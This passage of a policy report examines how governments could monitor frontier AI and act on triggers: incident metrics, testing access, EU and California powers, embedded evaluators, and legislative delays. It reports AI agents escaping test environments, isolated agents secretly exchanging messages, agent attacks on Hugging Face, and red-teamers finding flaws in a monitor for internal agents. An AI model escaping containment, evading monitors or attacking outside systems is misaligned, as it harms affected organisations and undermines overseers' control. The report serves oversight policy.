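The reports then have to be turned into a number. California's governor cited "dozens" of recent escapes from test environments in an announcement that Random Lengths News carried as *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A count like that is hard to use as a signpost because it can rise while AI systems become safer, as it could if use grew fourfold and a new law improved reporting.

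| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to AI agents | 100 million | 400 million |
| Incidents that occur | 40 | 80 |
| Share that developers report | 50% | 80% |
| Incidents reported | 20 | 64 |
| Reported incidents per 100 million tasks | 20 | 16 |
| Actual incidents per 100 million tasks | 40 | 20 |

The number of reports more than triples, although each task has become half as risky. Dividing by the number of tasks corrects for the growth in use but not for the better reporting, so the reported rate falls by only a fifth. Officials need the rate to judge whether the systems are getting safer, but they also need the total to track harm to the public, which rises from 40 incidents in the first year to 80 in the second.

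A changed definition can distort both figures. If California adopts its panel's proposal, reports will jump on the day the law takes effect. As with a reworded capability threshold, the state could ask developers to report under both definitions for a year. Officials also have to decide what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face breach is one incident if they count targets and 700 if they count agents. Common definitions would help, and the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would have a federal standards agency develop them for a voluntary national database.

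Classifying incidents by severity keeps many minor events from hiding a few serious ones. After the Washington collision, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined 944,179 commercial flights at Reagan National between October 2021 and December 2024. It found 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. That is about 1,600 encounters for every 100,000 flights, nine of them very close.

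The very close encounters happened about twice a month for more than three years before the collision. Legisletter's *H.R. 7613* describes a bill that would order an audit of why the FAA's own data systems failed to identify and reduce the danger. Collecting data on near misses did not produce a response in time. A person or agency needs to be responsible for the count and required to act when it reaches a set value.

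An AI scheme might use four classes.

| Class | What happened | Example | How to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A control failed, but the effects stayed inside the test environment | Isolated agents find a way to exchange messages | Watch the rate each quarter |
| 2 | A model reached an outside system without permission and did no known damage | An agent probes a government website | Start a review if the rate rises |
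| 3 | A model took private data, or compromised or disrupted somebody else's system | Hugging Face, Medicare | Act after a small number in a year |
| 4 | Death, serious injury or disruption of critical infrastructure | None among the cases above | Act on a single event |

Outsiders are more likely to notice class 3 and 4 events, so the counts depend less on a developer's willingness to report. But these events are rare, which makes trends hard to detect. If class 3 events occur twice a year on average, about one year in seven will have four or more by chance. A government that wants to detect a trend early has to look at classes 1 and 2, which have enough events to measure one, but for those classes officials depend most on what developers choose to report.

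## What governments can see of frontier AI development

The responsible authority cannot tell whether a trigger point has been reached without the relevant data, and developers hold most of that data, including incident records. Kolt and colleagues write that regulators continue to lack information, and warn that by the time anyone properly understands what a system can do, it may be too late to intervene.

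### One model from plan to spread

Suppose a developer decides on 1 January to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It trains the model from February to May, lets its own staff use it from 1 June, and sells it from 1 September. The developer has large revenues and intends to sell in Europe, so both California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act apply.

| Stage | What the developer knows | What a government may know | Under which power |
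|---|---|---|---|
| Planned run | Compute, cost and purpose | That the model will pass the EU's compute threshold | AI Act: notice to the Commission within two weeks |
| Training | Test scores of unfinished versions, failures of control | Whatever the Commission asks for | AI Act: information requests |
| Internal use | How well the model does real work, how many copies run, what goes wrong | A summary of the developer's own assessment of catastrophic risk | SB 53: every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
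| Release | Full test results, strength of the safeguards | The developer's report, and the results of any government tests | SB 53 and the AI Act for the report; usually the developer's consent for the tests |
| Spread | Customers' use, but little about copies once the weights are public | Whatever anyone can test, and reported incidents | None needed for open models; reporting laws for incidents |

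The Commission should hear about this model in mid-January, when little can be reported except its size. British or American testers might receive it in mid-August, if the developer agrees. By then the developer will have been using it for two and a half months. If the length of the tasks that the best models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 50% in that period.

If the trigger were the 42-hour time horizon in the earlier example, and the model reached it on 1 June, California would receive a summary of the developer's views on catastrophic risk by about the end of August. The summary would not have to include the time horizon.

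### The 2021 case for government monitoring

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that traditional ways of governing cannot keep pace with AI. They proposed that governments themselves invest in measuring the capabilities and effects of AI systems, so that officials could steer the technology better and notice new threats sooner. They suggested starting with pilot projects.

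Governments have since built part of this. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists similar institutes in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. When Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. It published its findings six days later.

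Governments lack monitoring that continues whether or not a developer cooperates. The institutes mostly test models that developers hand over, when the developers choose. As a result, they have a good record of models near release but very little information about those that companies are using internally.

### How the channels compare

| Channel | Can the developer refuse? | Does it reach unreleased models? | Who gets the result? |
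|---|---|---|---|
| UK testing | Yes | Usually shortly before release | The British government, which publishes some findings |
| US testing after the June 2026 order | Formally, yes | Before release | The US government |
| Commission requests and evaluations | Not without risking a fine | Unclear if the company alone uses the model | The EU's AI Office |
| SB 53 frameworks and reports | No | Yes, but only as the developer's own account | The public, and California's Office of Emergency Services |
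| Whistleblowers | It cannot lawfully punish protected staff | Yes | The state's attorney general or federal authorities |
| Evaluators inside the company | Yes, and it chooses them | Yes | The public, after redactions |

A government gets independent test results from the first three channels. For the others, it relies on the company's account, an employee's account, or what an evaluator may publish.

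### Claude Mythos 5.1 and voluntary testing

British pre-release testing worked well until September 2026. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that Britain's AI testing institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute. No developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to a Financial Times report cited in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

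Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a letter to a parliamentary committee in which the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access. The article also gives Anthropic's reason, that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". That is a weak explanation on its own, because a safety test does not require a general release. The institute had tested the first Mythos model, which Anthropic also offered only to selected partners.

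Pressure from Washington may explain more. In late September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, carried by Business Standard). A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems first, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

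The request may not have come before 1 September, so it may not have caused Anthropic's decision. But the company was dealing with the US government over who could use the model. According to tbreak, its launch announcement mentioned work with the government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. The official's account of a standing policy seems to conflict with the British institute's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week. Both can be true if American testers had already seen Astra.

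The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October report in The Telegraph that Washington had reversed the request. British access therefore became uncertain and then recovered within six weeks, though neither British law nor the quality of the institute's work had changed. Developers can still decline to give access.

De Zoete's defence was that the institute still tests "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". Testing a range is enough to follow the general trend, since one very capable model shows roughly what its competitors can soon build, but it is not enough for a trigger that imposes duties on a particular model. A developer that expects a bad result has the most reason to withhold its model, so the models the institute tests may look safer on average than the ones it does not test.

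Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to legal commentary on Mondaq. A British law could require testing before a model is sold in Britain. Such a law would have done little about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain, and it could not override an American export ban. *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, published by the Oxford Martin School, quotes Robert Trager of the University of Oxford, who asks whether the country has reliable access to frontier AI at all. For a government in Britain's position, an agreement with the United States to share test results may be as useful as a legal power to demand access to models.

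### The American framework

The Mondaq article says that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 was followed by voluntary testing frameworks for "covered frontier models". Outsiders know little about how the government tests models or what it does with the results. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, and that organisations on the left and right had jointly asked for its release. If this is the framework that followed the June order, nobody outside government can check which models it covers or what results would lead officials to act.

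The programme is formally voluntary, but developers have strong reasons to cooperate. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that the company cut off all its customers because it could not easily comply any other way. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls. By then, some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 with government approval.

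The United States therefore had the power to stop people using a model, even though its testing programme gave it no right to examine one. A developer that has been cut off from its customers for more than two weeks is likely to agree to the next request for a test. That may get officials the information they need, but it is a poor basis for a trigger, because the developer cannot tell in advance which results will bring an order.

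### Powers to compel information

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers to obtain information, and it has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can require a developer to hand over documents and answer questions. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The developer must then give access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

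To get data for a trigger, the Commission could ask every large developer the same question each quarter, such as what the highest time horizon it has measured on any model is, and track the answers over time. The Act ties such requests to checking compliance, so a developer might object to a routine survey unrelated to its duties.

The law is also unclear about models that a company uses only internally. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that guide courts, excludes purely internal use in some cases but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A power over models offered in Europe also does little when a developer offers its best model elsewhere. TNW reports that Anthropic gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the older Mythos 5 shortly after launching Mythos 5.1 in the United States.

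California's SB 53 relies on publication. Ziosi and colleagues call its approach "trust but verify" because it lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and what thresholds it uses. The developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe the kind of material removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

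Officials can learn from a published framework where a company has set its thresholds, but not how close its newest model is to them. They can check afterwards whether the company kept its promises, which is useful for enforcement but comes late for a trigger. SB 53 gives no state office the power to test a model, and Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

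### What employees can report

Whistleblowers can inform a government without management's approval. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general or federal authorities if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns.

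These protections don't cover many of the people who would know how close a trigger is to being reached. For example, an engineer who allocates computers to research projects may see that AI agents now use half of the computers, but have no safety role and no evidence of a specific danger. Disclosures also arrive too irregularly to be used to track trends. They are more useful as grounds for an inspection, such as when a safety researcher reports that the test results given to the Commission left out the highest scores.

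A warning can also matter politically without containing any measurement. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the resignation of the AI researcher Jacob Coxon and the Hugging Face attack did the most to build support for action in Congress. He also thinks stronger protection for AI whistleblowers might now get enough votes there to override a presidential veto.

### Evaluators inside the companies

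Since October 2026, METR has had staff inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

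Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute them in public without revealing what it had to remove. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

METR published a review of that August report's section on misalignment (models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) on 20 October, and a review of its section on automated research on 5 November. It also published the estimate, described earlier, of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. That estimate is close to the kind of figure a trigger needs.

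It is hard to tell how much employee-like access at Anthropic added, because METR was already reviewing the company's risk reports, and openly criticizing them, before October. In its updated review of the February report, METR concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how staff used its model. METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and cited its own earlier research showing that answers to such surveys can be badly calibrated. Employee-like access should help most with this kind of weakness, since evaluators can examine records of the work itself.

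In a similar exercise at OpenAI, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. Those six person-weeks of skilled work produced information about a company's oversight that no government test of a finished model would have revealed, although the number of vulnerabilities does not indicate how often agents would exploit them.

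A weakness of these reviews is that they are slow. The review of the automated research section came 66 to 96 days after the August report, depending on which day Anthropic issued it. METR has asked developers to allow timely publication and private interviews with staff, and to be open about the limits on access. A government could also require immediate notice to the authority when an evaluator believes a trigger has been reached, with the full review to follow.

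Companies choose their evaluators and decide what access to give them. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI select their evaluators and that both had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic had become more open as talks went on. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five elements it proposes for legislation. A law could let a regulator assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers, so that companies could not replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one.

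### Models at work before release

The largest gap in what governments can see is companies' internal use of their own models. A company benefits from using a new model for its own research immediately, and can sell it later. The model may then write code, run experiments and direct other agents for months before any public body tests it. Some models, such as the main one in the attack on Hugging Face, are never released to the public.

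In the broadest outside review of these models so far, which lasted a month, METR assessed whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI posed risks of misalignment. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, no company had made it remove information that mattered to its conclusions.

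The exercise shows that four competitors will let an outsider examine unreleased models, at least once. It would need repeating often to serve as a signpost. If time horizons double every four months, they would grow eightfold between annual exercises.

A company's own risk reports can also fall behind its models. METR noted in its review of Anthropic's February report that the report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so neither the report nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview. A rule that starts at commercial release has a similar gap because it excludes unreleased models by design. Amodei writes that Anthropic has long supported risk assessments for commercially released models. His November 2026 proposal also includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which no government could enforce without regular measurements taken before release.

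The simplest remedy is to start reporting duties when a developer first uses a model internally. The developer would notify the authority when its staff or agents start using a model more capable than any it has released, and would report the model's main test results within, say, two weeks. In the example at the start of this section, officials would then know the 42-hour reading by mid-June instead of in August or later.

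### The compute that AI spends on AI research

Officials could also watch how much computing power developers devote to automated research. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the capital share of AI research spending, which is the part spent on things such as compute rather than on people. That share should rise if agents replace researchers. Wiblin wants Congress to question OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under oath about which models they are training and with how much compute.

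Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires a developer to disclose how much compute its agents use for research. A useful disclosure would give both the company's total compute and the share its agents use for research. Suppose that share rises from 5% one year to 10% the next, while the total grows fourfold. The share has doubled, but the agents are using eight times as much compute.

Developers would also need a common definition of the compute used by AI agents. Agents use compute to run and may use far more on the experiments they start. If running the agents takes 2% of a company's compute and their experiments take another 40%, the company could report either 2% or 42%. The larger figure is a better guide to how much research people have handed over, although it includes experiments that a person designed and an agent only launched. An authority could collect both figures, along with the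 compute used for safety research.

Compute is easier to audit than a company's rating of how far AI "leads" its work, because data centres log the jobs they run. But compute only measures effort. A company might use a lot of it on agents that discover little, so if compute rises unexpectedly, officials should check what the agents have achieved.

### Objections and replies

Companies object that broad disclosure would expose trade secrets. Anthropic lists compute and training information among the things it will not publish. A person familiar with the laboratories' dealings told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that the same information may be both valuable property and evidence about a model's risks. But an authority needs much less information to run a trigger than the public would need to check it. The developer could report compute in bands, such as under 5%, 5 to 20% and over 20%,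 or an evaluator could certify that a model is above or below a stated value. The evidence would stay inside the company unless somebody disputed the result.

Information that a government collects can also leak, and a store of unreleased models would attract foreign intelligence services. METR's arrangement avoids much of this risk because its staff work on Anthropic's hardware. Governments could inspect models in the same way and keep only the results. Wiblin considers it entirely possible that China is already stealing model weights and has fuller access to American models than the US government does. That is conjecture, but denying officials access to a model is not enough to keep it secure.

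The fear that governments will misuse their access is harder to answer. A government that learns from a test that a model has a dangerous cyber capability also learns that it may have a useful weapon, or a reason to deny the model to its allies. Legislators can limit what officials may use the information for, and can separate the body that tests models from the agencies that buy or restrict them. They can also require the rules to be published, a requirement the American framework lacks. Refusing to share test results protects companies less than it may seem to, since the Commerce Department used export controls in June, which required no testing power.

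Finally, governments have few people who can do this work. The Star puts the British institute's backing at £360 million, or about $480 million, and the American centre's 2026 funding at about $10 million. Even spread over ten years, the British money would be nearly five times the American centre's 2026 funding each year. Placing a team of six in each of five American companies would take 30 people. At an assumed $300,000 each, they would cost $9 million, almost the centre's whole budget.

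More money would help, but governments also compete with AI companies for the same experts. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues had 13 authors, one of whom now works at the California office that receives incident reports and another at Anthropic. One of the report's advisers has moved to OpenAI. Kolt and colleagues expect that automated evaluation, despite its risks, may become necessary where manual oversight cannot cover enough systems. An authority that used one developer's model to test another's would still need its own skilled staff to check that the first model was reliable.

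## How long governments take from decision to enforceable duty

However closely a government monitors AI developers, it can compel them to act only if a law allows it. If no such law exists when a trigger point is reached, legislators have to pass one, and it may take years before developers face an enforceable duty. A duty is enforceable once it is in effect and an authority can compel compliance or punish violations. The European Union took more than five years from the first draft of the AI Act to the day it could fine the developer of a general-purpose model. In June 2026 the United States took three days to restrict two new models, because it used powers it already had.

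### What each stage is for

The delay can have six stages.

| Stage | What happens | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Legislators decide to deal with a problem | Collecting evidence and judging whether a law is needed |
| Passage | They negotiate, amend and vote | Finding mistakes, hearing the people affected, winning enough support for the law to last |
| Entry into force | The text becomes law | Letting everybody know what it requires |
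| Detailed rules and standards | Officials and technical committees make general duties specific | Telling companies what counts as compliance |
| Compliance period | Companies change their products, contracts and staffing | Letting them obey without withdrawing products |
| Enforcement | An authority gains the power to investigate and fine | Hiring staff and setting up fair procedures |

The stages can overlap, as when technical committees write standards while companies prepare. A law can also skip some stages. For example, a law that only requires companies to publish documents may need no standards.

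The agenda stage is easy to leave out of an estimate because it has no official start. Governor Newsom of California vetoed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and set up a group of experts instead. Legislators used the group's framework to write SB 53, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025), and Newsom signed it about a year after the veto. The extra year produced a weaker law that Anthropic supported, though Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI still lobbied against it. CalMatters reports that in September 2026 Newsom asked his agencies for recommendations on outside evaluators and a "kill switch", both similar to parts of the bill he had vetoed.

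Britain is still at the agenda stage. According to Mondaq, the government had been hinting at an AI bill for some time but had not published a consultation by mid-September.

### The AI Act in months

The AI Act has separate timetables for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems. High-risk systems include AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, or that acts as a safety part in products such as medical devices. The dates below come from *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the Act's amended timetable, and from the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), the law that amended it. The months run from the European Commission's proposal.

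| Milestone | Date | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| Bans on certain uses apply | February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission can fine developers of those models | August 2026 | 63 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 79 (originally 63) |
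| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 87 (originally 75) |

Legislators scheduled the duties partly by urgency. According to the European Commission's *Recital 179*, the bans came first because the uses they covered posed an unacceptable risk, although they would take full effect only once authorities existed to enforce them. Radel-Cormann (2025) writes in *Early application of the AI Act* that the duties on general-purpose models started a year before most of the Act because such models were advancing and spreading so fast.

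For those models, 51 months overstates the EU's reaction time, because the Commission's proposal contained no duties for them and legislators added some during the negotiations. The duties took effect 32 months after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the fines 44 months after it. Adding rules for a new danger to a bill already under negotiation is faster than starting another bill, but a government cannot count on a suitable bill being under negotiation when a new danger appears.

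The table understates the delay for older models, because a developer whose model was on the market before August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply.

### Why some duties arrive sooner

The American states have moved faster, at least after signature.

| Law | Signed | Duty | Duty starts | Months after signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Publish safety frameworks, report incidents | January 2026 | 3 |
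| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Publish safety plans, report incidents | January 2027 | 12 |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 14 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | July 2026 | Yearly independent audits | 2028 | At least 17 |

The compliance period depends heavily on what the law requires. Most of the large developers had already published a safety framework when Newsom signed SB 53, so three months was enough to revise it. An audit needs auditors with the right skills and some agreement on what they should check, and neither was well established when Illinois passed its law. New York's duties resemble California's but took four times as long to start, so the content of a duty does not fully explain the length of the compliance period.

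The table includes only laws that passed, so an estimate for a new law based on it will be too short. It leaves out proposals that are still pending or have failed. Tam lists proposals in Congress for audits, incident reports and shutdown powers that have support from both parties but have not become law. SB 1047 never became law either.

### When a duty applies but nobody can enforce it

From August 2025 to August 2026, developers of general-purpose models had duties under the AI Act, but the Commission could not fine them for a breach. The year gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, time to recruit staff and learn how the companies worked, but it also let developers ignore the rules with little risk beyond damage to their reputations. Anyone who needs a company to comply against its interests will therefore underestimate the lead time by a year if they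 count only to the date when the duty applies.

Enforcing a duty in an individual case then adds further time. Under the Omnibus, a national authority can ask the AI Office to act against an AI system that the Office alone supervises. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. The investigation, the company's defence and any appeal come after that.

Products already on sale may escape the new duties. If a company sells one copy of a lending system in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies after the high-risk duties start in December, until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same. Legislators have good reason to exempt existing products, since a bank might otherwise have to switch off software it depends on, but combining an exemption with a long compliance period rewards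 companies that release early.

The same exemption would matter a great deal for an open model, because users can keep running the exempt version indefinitely, but it would be less damaging for a frontier model that its developer replaces within months.

### Why Europe postponed the high-risk duties

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the material companies needed to comply was not ready. The Act relies on harmonised standards, technical documents that translate a legal duty such as "accuracy" into steps a company can take and an inspector can check. A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the law. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the committee writing the standards did not expect the full set before December 2026, four months after the planned start date.

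Besides missing standards, the official reasons in the Omnibus include late alternative guidance and delays by some member states in setting up the national authorities and the system for certifying products. A developer that needed a certificate might therefore have found nobody able to issue one.

Businesses were worried about the August date, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, and the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Its explanatory memorandum presents the proposal as part of a wider campaign to make Europe more competitive. The Commission says one aim of that campaign is to reduce burdens on business. The delay therefore had a political motive as well as a practical one, and late standards alone do not show that sixteen extra months were necessary.

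Two European data protection bodies accepted that some reordering might be justified but warned against making core protections depend too much on when the standards arrived. They worried that companies could sell high-risk systems without the safeguards for long periods, as Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains. Machine Herald (2026), a news site that uses an AI model to write its articles, reports that 127 civil society organisations urged the Commission to abandon the Omnibus plans altogether. It also cites a warning from the campaign group Finance Watch that somebody refused a loan by a biased model might never learn that a model had been involved.

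The Commission had proposed something close to a trigger. Duties for hiring and lending systems would start six months after it confirmed that the standards and guidance were available, and no later than December 2027. Duties for AI in products would start twelve months after confirmation, and no later than August 2028. If the Commission had confirmed this in December 2026, the duties could have started in June 2027 for hiring and lending systems and in December 2027 for AI in products.

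SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) criticised the uncertainty the Commission's scheme would create. Parliament and the Council instead chose fixed dates, the latest the scheme allowed. Companies can now plan around a known date, but if the standards arrive in December 2026, the duties will start six to eight months later than they would have under the scheme.

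Tying a start date to readiness also gives companies that want more time a reason to work slowly on the standards they help write. A latest date limits how much time they can gain. Fixed dates hold only as long as legislators are willing to keep them, and Europe has now moved these once.

There could be another delay. Under the Omnibus, the Commission should have supporting measures ready "in due time", but that passage gives no date for the standards. The Omnibus does set a deadline of 2 September 2027 for guidance on how companies should monitor high-risk systems after sale, only three months before the first duties for these systems start.

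The duties for general-purpose models and the Commission's power to fine their developers follow a separate timetable, which the Omnibus did not change. The Omnibus is therefore not evidence that Europe has postponed frontier AI rules. It is better evidence about triggers that depend on detailed technical standards that are still unfinished.

### How fast legislators can move

The Omnibus took just over eight months from publication to entry into force, compared with 39 for the original Act. The Commission published it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The member states agreed their negotiating position by 13 March (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026) and reached a deal with Parliament in early May.

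PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* notes that legislators intended to finish before 2 August, because the old rules would otherwise have started to apply. They finished six days before the deadline. A government that wants a fast decision can create the same pressure by writing into law a default that takes effect on a stated date unless legislators agree on something else.

Eight months is still a poor estimate for a new set of duties, because the Omnibus mostly amended an existing law and much of it reduced the burden on the companies it covered. Even after the deal in early May, the two institutions still had to vote on, sign and publish the text, which entered into force nearly twelve weeks later.

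The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. It applies from 2 December 2026, four months after the Omnibus entered into force and under thirteen months after the Commission's proposal. The harm was already visible and few people were willing to defend such systems in public, advantages that a trigger based on forecasts of harm will rarely have.

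### The suspension of Fable 5

The US Commerce Department issued its June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch because of a disputed "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, according to Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). It withdrew the export licence requirement after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

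The department could act so fast because existing export control law let it issue such an order to a single company. It did not have to wait for a new law or standard, and Anthropic complied at once.

The speed of the order made it harder to assess. Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls of its kind. It also reports Anthropic's complaints that the problem was narrow and that the government had not supplied detailed written evidence. Without that evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the order was justified or a false alarm.

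Export controls were also poorly suited to the danger, because they restrict access by foreigners and an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

The order did give the government leverage. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. In a statement included in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. A legislature could pass such a statute in advance and let officials use it within days.

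### Executive orders and emergency rules

A governor or president can sign an executive order in an afternoon, but the order mostly directs the government's own agencies and can bind companies only where an existing statute provides the power. President Biden's order of October 2023 applied to AI developers because it relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require information from industry. President Trump revoked it, which shows how easily a successor can undo such an order. Governor Newsom's order of 18 September 2026 asked experts to consider a shutdown requirement but did not impose one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

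Emergency rules last longer and require more preparation than most people expect. American federal agencies normally publish a draft rule and invite comments before issuing the final version. If an agency has good cause to skip that step, it can issue an interim final rule that applies immediately and take comments afterwards. California agencies can issue emergency regulations that expire after 180 days unless the agency renews them or makes them permanent. In both cases, the agency must already have legal authority over the subject, and a court may strike the rule down if it finds that the agency had no good reason to hurry.

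This last risk matters for a planned trigger because a judge may ask why an agency that had a finished rule ready for a year skipped consultation when the trigger fired. The agency can avoid the problem by consulting on the draft while the indicator is still well below the trigger point, so that only the decision to issue the rule remains.

### California's thirty days

On 23 November 2026, California Governor Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation to extend the state's AI safety rules, and he asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that the package included a power to order an emergency shutdown. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reports that he expected the same laws to come "five, six months later" if they were left to his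 successor.

The legislative calendar made the governor's deadline almost impossible to meet. California's legislators had finished their regular business on 31 August, about six weeks after Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes how they passed dozens of AI and privacy bills that day, after which the governor had 30 days to sign or veto them. His order asking for recommendations on loss of control came on 18 September, too late to influence any of those bills.

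The two-year session formally ended on 30 November, and all pending bills expired. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), Chris Micheli, an expert on the Legislature, explains that the new members would meet for about two hours on 7 December and then adjourn until 4 January 2027, the day governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Passing anything by 23 December would have required a special session, which Micheli thought unlikely.

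As of 2 December, nobody had called a special session and no bill had passed. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that four lawmakers had drafted bills from the administration's 85-page report. Senator Becker had proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Senator McNerney one on safety standards and compulsory evaluations. Becerra had called the report a starting point and promised to move quickly, but had not committed to a special session.

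Even if the laws had passed within 30 days of Newsom's request, most of the delay would have come before it. He made the request 130 days after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, and 59 of those days were the time he gave his agencies to write recommendations. Passage by 23 December would have brought the total to 160 days. If his estimate of five or six months is right, the laws will pass ten or eleven months after the breach.

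Ordinary California laws usually take effect on the 1 January after enactment, so a bill that Becerra signed in June 2027 might impose no duty until 2028. CalMatters reports that a law passed in a special session could take effect immediately.

Deciding what the state should do took most of the 130 days. California could have asked for the recommendations before any breach, with instructions to publish draft bills if agents attacked an outside company. The state would then have had a bill ready in July, while the legislature was still in session.

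To save some of the remaining time, Newsom planned an executive order for the week of 7 December that would let agencies start administrative work before the bills pass. Some of that work will be wasted if legislators change the bills, and Becerra can cancel the order within a month. But wasted work on hiring an evaluator or planning an office would be a small loss compared with several months of delay, and most versions of the law would need both.

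### What shortens the delay, and at what price

How long a government needs depends mainly on what it already has when it decides to act.

| Already in place | Still to do | Time in one recent case |
|---|---|---|
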